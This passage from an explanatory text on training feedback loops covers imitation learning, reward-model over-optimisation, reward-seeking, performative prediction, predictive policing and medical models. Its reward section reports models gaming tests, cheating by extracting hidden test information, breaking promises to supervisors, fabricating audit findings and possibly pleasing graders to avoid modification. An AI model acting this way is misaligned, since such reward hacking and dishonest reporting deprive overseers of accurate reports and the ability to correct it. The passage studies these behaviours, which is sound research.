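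The natural design gives the module the model's action as an input. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action. The module can subtract the model's 5 mm, but it still has to work out the operator's 7 mm from the camera images. It gains nothing from the large model's abilities, and a small module with little data is unlikely to learn that action on its own.

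They solve this by hiding the model's action from the module. With two hours of human data, the complete method raised the success rate from 10.0% for the uncorrected model to 53.3% on a real task of inserting a plug into a socket. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding the action.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal explanation of the driving failures. A confounder usually means a hidden common cause, but the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe all the relevant variables. Spencer and colleagues argue that behaviour cloning would learn to ignore the brake light if it had unlimited data covering every combination of brake light and road conditions, and a policy class that contained the expert. They therefore attribute the failures to a shortage of data or an inadequate policy class, with feedback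 making the errors worse because the policy's mistakes affect its next inputs.

The two accounts largely agree about what happens but differ on what to fix. If the cause is covariate shift, a developer can correct for the situations the policy reaches. If the policy uses the wrong cues, the developer should find and remove them. Either fix could work for the driver who switches once every ten seconds. Only 1% of the recorded steps show that the previous action is a bad guide, so more examples of switching would help, and so would hiding the previous action.

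More data doesn't always help. In the case Guo and colleagues describe, the problem remains no matter how many takeovers the module learns from. They consider the broader dispute unresolved and note that no single inexpensive remedy has worked in all the known cases.

Spencer and colleagues also accept that a cloned policy can fail even with unlimited data if the expert used hidden information. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this in a simulated recommendation system, where the expert could see the full context. For a policy that can't see the context, a change in the context's distribution is concept shift. The imitating policy did as well as possible when that distribution was the same as in training, and worse the more it changed.

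### Stopping when the demonstrations no longer apply

Sometimes the environment changes, as when a car trained on dry roads drives on ice. Demonstrations from dry roads may not show what the expert would do on ice. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) therefore let the policy stop partway through a task. Their method needs full demonstrations from the training environment. It also needs recordings from the new environment, such as dashcam footage from another city, that show the situations the expert met but not the expert's actions.

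The method, SeqRejectron, keeps every candidate policy that matches all the demonstrations. One of them acts, and a few others serve as *validators*. The acting policy continues as long as the validators would all take the same action, and stops at their first disagreement because the demonstrations no longer determine what to do. The recordings from the new environment help select validators that will disagree before the acting policy departs from the expert.

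For experts who don't act at random, Goel and colleagues guarantee with high probability that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new one, it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. With n demonstrations and n recordings, the rate of stopping in training and the shortfall against the expert in the new environment, as a share of the highest possible cost, are both at most of the order of √(log|Π|/n). Halving these bounds takes about four times as much data. The environment can change in any way, but the same expert must have produced both sets of data, and the candidate policies must include the expert's. A weaker guarantee holds if the candidates only come close to it.

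The guarantee does not limit how often the policy stops in the new environment, so after a large change it could stop on nearly every run. The basic version also does not cover what happens after the stop, which is a serious omission for a car on a motorway. In another version, the expert takes over and the guarantee covers the whole run, but this assumes that an expert is always available and can be used without penalty.

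Goel and colleagues tested an approximate form of the method, with the expert taking over, in five simulated environments. It closed between 51% and 99.8% of the gap between the cloned policy and the expert, while stopping in 1.6% to 6.2% of runs in the training environment. In four of the five, simpler rules based on disagreement between policies did about as well. The method helped little when the change didn't lead to unfamiliar situations in time. A simulated walking robot that was shoved once at the start of a run gained nothing from the method, because the later situations looked like those in training.

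## What does training by reward select for?

The cloned policies in the last section learned by copying an expert's actions. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a policy instead tries something, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This happens whatever the reason for the high score, so a behaviour can spread because of luck, a flaw in the scoring or a coincidence in the training tasks, as well as because it is good.

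Suppose a developer trains a language model to write code. Automated tests grade each attempt, and the next version of the model learns to imitate the attempts that passed. In 10% of attempts, the model finds the tests and, contrary to the developer's intent, writes code that fits only the expected answers. These attempts pass 80% of the time, while the other attempts pass 50% of the time. The tailored attempts will make up 0.08/(0.08 + 0.45), or 15%, of the examples for the next version. If the pass rates don't change, their share will reach 54% after five rounds and 92% after ten.

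### The best-looking of ten options

Selection can mislead even when the errors are random. Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. No estimate is biased, but the highest of the ten will be 1.54 on average, so someone who picks that option will expect 1.54 and get 0. With 100 options, they would expect 2.51. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

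Usually some options really are better than others. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten estimates averages 2.18, and the option it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average. Picking it is still much better than picking at random, but the gain is only half of what the estimate promised. The standard correction shrinks each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + (estimate − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

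Here τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² the variance of the errors, so the factor is one half. Shrinking equally noisy estimates doesn't change their order, but if some are noisier than others, it can change which option comes first.

Developers face the same problem when they compare many models on one test set and report the winner's score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) lists this "winner's curse of model selection" among the effects of choosing the top scorer when scores are noisy. Testing the winner again on new cases gives an unbiased estimate of its performance.

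### Rarely tried actions in old records

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on records of past actions and their results, without letting it try anything new. The records contain few examples of unusual actions, so the estimates of those actions' results are the noisiest.

Suppose the profit on a single loan has a standard deviation of £360. A lender has made 3,600 standard loans, which earned £20 each on average, and has tried ten unusual sets of terms on 36 applicants each. The standard error, which measures the typical chance error in an average, is £6 for the standard loan and £60 for each of the others. If the unusual terms all earn £0 in the long run, the highest of their ten averages will be about 1.54 × £60, or £92, so a policy that chooses the highest average will usually switch to terms that earn nothing.

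A pessimistic, or conservative, method lowers each estimate according to its uncertainty. If the lender subtracts two standard errors, the standard loan scores £20 − £12 = £8 and the alternative with the highest estimate scores £92 − £120 = −£28, so the policy keeps the standard loan.

This rule comes with a guarantee. Let V(a) be the true value of action a, and suppose that every true value lies within b(a) of its estimate. The policy chooses the action with the highest lower limit, L(a), which is the estimate minus b(a). If a* is the best action, then

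V(a*) − V(a) ≤ V(a*) − L(a) ≤ V(a*) − L(a*) ≤ 2b(a*)

The first step holds because V(a) is at least L(a), and the second because the policy preferred a to a*. The loss therefore depends only on how well the records cover the best action, and large errors about other actions don't increase it. In the example, the lender can lose at most £24 per loan if the standard loan is best, but up to £240 if one of the unusual loans is best.

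That second figure reflects the drawback of pessimism. Suppose one set of unusual terms really earns £80, and the 36 loans made on those terms happen to show exactly that. The policy still rejects the terms because their lower limit is −£40. The lender would need just over 100 such loans before the policy chose these terms, but it won't collect that evidence if the policy never offers them. A larger markdown keeps the policy closer to past practice, including past mistakes.

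In tasks with many steps, overestimates can also build up. A common method called Q-learning estimates the value of action a in situation s as the immediate reward r plus the value of the best action in the next situation, s′:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Taking the maximum tends to pick an action whose value is overestimated, and the error then passes into the estimate for the earlier step. Offline training can't correct the error by trying the action and observing the result. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the records. Other methods restrict the policy to actions close to the recorded ones.

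Pessimism about chance errors doesn't protect against hidden information. In the example of the loan officer who saw a reassuring sign, the records showed a default rate of 15.5% when the true rate was 25%. Adding two standard errors would raise the estimate only to 18.5%, still below the lender's 20% cut-off.

### When training finds the reward model's mistakes

Developers of language models often can't write a program that scores an answer. Instead they ask people which of two answers is better and fit a *reward model* to the choices:

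P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is again the logistic function. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Since the score is only an estimate of what people would prefer, training also favours answers that the reward model overrates. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

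The optimiser's curse explains only part of this. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, choosing answers with higher scores keeps raising quality, though by less than it raises the scores. Quality declines only if one of those assumptions fails, for example because the reward model makes huge errors on unusual answers or rewards something that harms an answer, such as padding.

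Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers optimised answers against the small models and checked them with the large one. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For that method, the gain in gold score followed

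gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The researchers estimated α and β from the results. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and is back to zero at d = 4. For RL, a similar formula with log d inside the brackets fitted the results. Larger reward models and more training labels gave better gold scores. But the gold model was itself only a stand-in, so the experiment couldn't show when people would have noticed a decline.

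The form of the reward also matters. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted such behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to assert conclusions it hadn't established.

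Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, a method that was harder to game. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because the auditor otherwise raised too many false alarms. With both changes, audit quality improved steadily over three passes through the training data and reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Over-optimisation therefore isn't inevitable in a given training run, although the effect of training beyond three passes is unknown.

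The strongest models still game tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The paper also cites experiments from 2025 in which training on overt cheating increased misaligned behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

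### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a video game, an agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' work, says the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent's skills carry over to new cases, but its behaviour serves a different goal from the intended one.

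Nothing in the reward favoured one goal over the other. Running right and seeking the coin both earned full marks on every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not have separated them. Which one the agent learned depended on other things, such as which was easier to learn. (The driver who seemed to brake because of a dashboard light is a similar case, except that there the policy copied actions.)

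The usual remedy is to add cases in which the two goals lead to different rewards. Suppose the coin lies elsewhere in 2% of levels, and an agent that only runs right misses it there. Under the imitation scheme in the coding example, the ratio of coin-seeking to running right would grow by about 2% each round, reaching 7.5 times its starting value after 100 rounds. But developers have to think of the difference between the goals before they can add such levels. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, a clue its developers had not intended it to use.

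### Does a model follow its grader?

For a language model, the grader's approval can be the equivalent of the right-hand end of the level. One model may do what its developers intended, while another may predict what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two models behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

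To measure this, they changed those beliefs by training each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the model couldn't just imitate an example. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

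A change in behaviour would still have been ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs. In one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. If R is the share of the model's programs that use style f, the measure is

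gap = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(users prefer f)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with fictional European laws.

The researchers first checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two models, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training, since the original model had already leaned towards the grader.

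They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused RL run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, whichever authority it conflicted with. Differences in how much the models followed each of the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and smaller or uncertain on the other two.

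Coding style is harmless, so another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed it to finish its task. Documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
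|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at a high rate before it saw any documents, and learning that the grader rewards finishing left the rate almost unchanged. It broke its promise much less often after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The late version could therefore keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test that gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

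Models that others had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader's preferences more. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The increase during RL may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the researcher vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce it, or the documents may have worked less well. One failed replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

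### How a trait spreads during training

An equation from evolutionary biology helps to explain why some traits become more common. The Price equation, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) sets out alongside related models of selection, splits the change in the average of a trait z into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[wΔz] / w̄

In the coding example, z is 1 if an attempt is tailored to the tests and 0 if not, and w is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The average pass rate, w̄, is 53%. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.027, and dividing it by 0.53 gives 0.051, the rise in the share of tailored attempts from 10% to 15%. The last term covers changes between an attempt and its copy, and is zero if the next version imitates the passing attempts faithfully.

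The covariance measures association, so a trait can spread without causing success. If tailored attempts tend to contain long comments, long comments will become more common too.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures in RL training that make a model's traits more or less common. The aim is to replace qualitative arguments about reward-seeking with measurements, and to identify which pressures a developer would have to change. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

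A toy calculation, separate from their framework, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a model passes a task 50% of the time by ordinary problem-solving, 80% of the time by a trick that works only in that environment, and 65% of the time by working out what the grader rewards. The first two methods start out equally common, and the third is a tenth as common as either. The developer divides 12 rounds of training equally among the environments. Each environment needs its own trick, but practice at working out what the grader rewards carries over to all of them.

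| Environments | Rounds in each | Ordinary problem-solving | Local trick | Guessing what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | under 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 13% | 55% | 31% |
| 12 | 1 | 20% | 32% | 47% |

With more environments, each trick gets less practice, while guessing what the grader wants is practised in all 12 rounds. This result assumes that practice in one environment carries over to the others. If careful problem-solving passed more often than guessing what the grader wants, varied training would favour careful problem-solving instead.

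*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor.

Van der Weij and colleagues developed the theory behind their framework and also tested the framework on actual RL training, which supports using it to describe how traits spread. Whether variety made o3 more reward-seeking is a separate question. Højmark and colleagues can't tell from their experiment, because they followed a single run and had no equally long but less varied run for comparison.

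### Other explanations for following the grader

Højmark and colleagues examined two possible explanations for why later versions of o3 respond more to the documents, and found that neither adequately explained the rise. Later versions might learn better from the documents, or they might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. The small changes in the gaps between users, leadership and law also count against these explanations, since a general improvement in learning should have affected those gaps too.

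Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that RL made facts about graders especially easy to recall during coding. In one published example, a late version of the model recalled the grader's preference for single quotation marks but not OpenAI leadership's preference for double ones, and it followed the grader without considering any conflict. The researchers picked that example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happened, but they also report that models recalled the documents poorly on some tasks. In another example, the model recalled both preferences and broke its promise anyway, which fits reward-seeking better.

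A model may also please the grader for reasons other than reward, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that doesn't separate these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. If the grader no longer had any power over the model, a model that valued approval for its own sake might keep seeking it, while one that used approval to avoid modification would no longer have a reason to.

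Some high-scoring behaviour may need no beliefs about graders. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing models by the computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can activate. For example, training could reinforce a habit of skipping difficult tests because it scored well, even if the model had no general tendency to work out what the grader wants.

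RL can even strengthen a habit that earns no more than its alternatives. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls attention to such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In a basic form of RL, each update changes a strategy's underlying score in proportion to

p × (r − r̄)

where p is how often the model uses the strategy, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose two strategies both earn 1, the model uses one of them 30% of the time and the other 10%, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so the updates are proportional to 0.18 and 0.06. The more common strategy pulls further ahead although the reward is indifferent between the two. A habit's growth during RL is therefore not proof that the reward favoured it.

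Reward can also spread traits that developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used RL on realistic scenarios to reinforce beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas not covered by the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The models may have acquired good dispositions that generalise, but a reward-seeking model could also do well on many such benchmarks if it recognised what they reward. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the models false beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and checking whether the good behaviour persists.

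## What happens when a system's decisions shape its next training data?

In the last section's coding example, each version of the model learned from the previous version's attempts. Lenders, hospitals and police forces create a similar loop when they retrain a policy on recent cases. The policy influences decisions, the decisions change what happens to people and which outcomes are recorded, and the new records train the next version.

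*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher payments then make default more likely.

### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary training assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, but in the performative setting the distribution depends on which model is in use. D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that arises when the bank uses a model with parameters θ, such as its weights. D(θ) can differ between models because outcomes change, as with the interest rate, or because applicants change their files, for instance by closing credit lines to get a better score.

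The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case and ℓ is the error, or loss. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

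Stable and optimal models can differ, as in this version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues. Half of a lender's applicants are of type A and half are of type B. If everyone paid the same interest rate, 70% of type A and 30% of type B would miss a payment. The lender instead sets rates by predicted risk. The true risk rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below. The table shows type A, and type B is its mirror image.

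| Model | Prediction for type A | Type A borrowers who then miss a payment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model correctly predicts how borrowers behave once its predictions have influenced them. The optimal model's predictions are more extreme than borrowers' actual behaviour, but they push that behaviour towards the extremes, where it is easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and type A borrowers are worse off under this model than under any other in the table.

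### When retraining settles down

In the example, each round of retraining closes four fifths of the remaining gap to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

εβ/γ < 1

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. It limits how far the distribution of cases can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. The slope of the loss tells the training process which way to move the parameters and how hard, and β limits how much that slope can change when a case changes slightly.
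- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss. It measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how firmly the data hold the parameters in place.

If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. For a loss with curvature γ, the lowest points, which are the retrained models, are then at most βεd/γ apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings the two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

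If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a traffic jam at 50% or more, and otherwise all use it. A forecast of 100% keeps the road clear, so the retrained app forecasts 0%. That causes a jam, so the next retraining returns the forecast to 100%, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss isn't strongly convex, however weakly people react.

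Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss is strongly convex and does not change too quickly from case to case. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which εβ/γ is between one half and 1 and retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk of any model. So when a lender's model stops changing, the lender knows only that the model fits the data it produces.

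### Retraining on accepted applicants only

The convergence result assumes that the lender sees the outcome of every case. If the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, retraining can go wrong even when nobody reacts to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example in which every applicant would repay.

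Each applicant has a single feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model predicts a chance of repayment of σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function and θ can range from 0 to a limit B. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%. Raising the prediction for one type of applicant lowers it for the other. Since applicants with x = −1 are nine times as common, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives both types a predicted chance of 50%, so the lender accepts everyone.

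If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only the applicants with x = 1, and all of them repay. Retraining on these loans pushes the prediction for x = 1 as high as possible, so θ jumps to B, the allowed value furthest from the right answer, and stays there with further retraining. If B is 3, the model predicts a 95% chance of repayment for the accepted type and 5% for the refused type. Its average loss is 0.05 on the accepted loans but 2.75 across all applicants, compared with 0.69 for the right model. The model looks excellent on the lender's own records, but the lender permanently refuses 90% of its applicants, although all of them would repay.

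The example is deliberately extreme, since most real models have a constant term that would let them predict that everyone repays. But it shows that satisfying the convergence condition offers no protection here. The world never changes, so ε is 0 and the condition holds by the widest possible margin.

Selective labels can also hide unfairness from a lender that checks for it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers *equality of opportunity*, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. If the lender computes this chance only among accepted applicants, all of whom got loans, it is 100% for every group and the measured gap is always zero.

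### Allowing for the worst case

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo propose a remedy that also uses refused applicants' files. Like Chen and colleagues' range-based classifier, it minimizes the worst-case loss, given a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each refused applicant's chance of repayment. The expected loss on an applicant is linear in that chance, so the worst case is at l or u. The method trains on actual outcomes for accepted applicants and on a smooth version of the worst case for refused ones.

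If ordinary retraining with all outcomes would converge, the model stays within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the stable model in the long run, where κ is the largest difference that the missing outcomes can make in one round of retraining. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that their method itself converges.

Assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates narrows the limits. Suppose applicants with a credit score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and the lender knows that each point on the score changes the rate by at most 1 percentage point. Then applicants with a score of 50 repay between 60% and 80% of the time, even if the lender has never accepted one.

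A simulation based on American credit scores tested the method with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. The model also had to treat Black and white applicants similarly. Of the methods compared, the worst-case method ended closest to the stable model that retraining would reach if every applicant's outcome were known. Adding accepted loans from earlier rounds barely improved ordinary retraining. A standard correction that assumes everyone has some chance of acceptance became unstable, because a fixed cut-off gives many people no chance.

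In these tests, the researchers gave the method the true limit on how fast repayment rates change. A real lender can't learn that limit from accepted applicants alone. The researchers' estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants was almost twice the true limit. Using that estimate increased the distance to the stable model from 0.212 to 0.363, but hardly changed the prediction error. The remedy therefore works best if the lender already knows something about applicants it would normally refuse, or accepts some of them to find out.

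In the example where everyone repays, the method alone isn't enough to stop the lender from refusing good applicants. If the lender knows nothing about the refused type and sets the limits at 0% and 100%, θ settles at about 0.11 instead of jumping to B. This is much closer to 0, but the model still gives the common type a 47% chance of repayment, just below the cut-off, so the lender still refuses 90% of its applicants. If the lender knew that both types repay equally often, the method would reach θ = 0 and the lender would accept everyone.

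### Patrols that follow the records

A police force that sends patrols where it has recorded the most crime creates a similar loop, because patrols record the crimes they find. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with coloured balls in an urn. One officer covers two areas, and each ball stands for a recorded incident, with a different colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

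Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. To match patrols to crime, the officer should spend 11 days out of 21 in B. If the urn starts out balanced, B produces 11 of every 21 new records at first. But these records send more patrols to B, which then produces more than 11 of every 21. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100%. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random rather than even, and its odds depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

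Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents, using estimates of actual drug use. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where the police go. If reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the model's equations give the busier area about 60% of patrols. That is much closer to the correct share, but it assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

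The proposed fix is to discard records of discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit an area. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, the police drop 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B. When the areas have equal crime, this leaves 9% of the possible records from each (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B). The police can do this without changing the software. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right ratio, while the uncorrected ones varied wildly between runs.

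Ensign and colleagues warn that the fix may fail if recorded crime doesn't track actual crime, and there is considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. Filtering also can't help in an area police have stopped visiting, because they make no discoveries there to keep. These results all come from mathematics and simulation, so they show how the loop can arise but not how much it has distorted policing in any city.

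### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

In the pneumonia example, asthmatic patients did well because doctors already gave them intensive care. A medical model can also change the treatment and so bring about the outcome it predicted.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves treatment for the patients likely to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

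With illustrative numbers and equally large groups, the result looks like this:

| Treatment | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because its use has widened the gap between the groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would count this as a success. Conversely, if a hospital that had treated only slow-growing tumours extended treatment to everyone, survival would rise but the AUC would fall, and the hospital might withdraw the policy for that reason.

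A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual rates, would at least reveal a change here, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But good calibration isn't evidence that a model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no treatments, or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. Their proofs cover a single yes-or-no feature and hospitals that previously treated either everyone or no one, and use no patient data. More complicated cases may behave differently, but the simple one is enough to show that accuracy after deployment can't establish that a model is safe.

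Retraining a model on outcomes that its predictions influenced can reinforce those predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops giving these patients ECMO, and they die. When it retrains the model on the new records, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital has no way of noticing.

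Acting on a model's correct prediction can make the prediction look wrong in later data. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will collapse and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Retraining on such records without accounting for the treatment could teach the model to predict low risk for similar patients.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This could slow the loop, but it leaves less data, and a hospital that always follows the model will have no such patients. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These require either trial data or the assumption that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the doctors.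 To test whether a model helps patients, both groups of researchers recommend randomly choosing which clinicians or hospitals use it and comparing their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can be slow, expensive or unethical.

### Exploring on purpose

The lender that refuses 90% of its applicants could escape its loop by accepting a few of them. Inconsistent screeners sometimes do this by accident, as in Cowgill's model. An exploring algorithm does it deliberately by adding a margin to uncertain estimates, whereas the pessimistic methods in the last section subtract one. Suppose an employer estimates that one candidate has a 20% chance of being hired after an interview, give or take 2 points, and another has a 15% chance, give or take 10. An algorithm that ranks candidates by the estimates alone interviews the first. One that ranks them by the top of each range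 interviews the second, because 25% is higher than 22%. If candidates like the second do badly, the margin shrinks and the algorithm stops favouring them.

Li and colleagues used 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large American company between 2016 and 2019 to compare these approaches with each other and with the company's recruiters. Both algorithms started from the company's past records and added new interview results as they went.

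| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning (best estimate) | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm (optimistic value) | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Supervised learning found more candidates the company would hire, but it also cut these groups' share of interviews by more than half, which would leave even fewer records of them to learn from. The exploring algorithm led to about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than supervised learning, but still did far better than the recruiters.

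These are estimates, because neither algorithm chose anyone in reality. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes of applicants who never got an interview in three ways:

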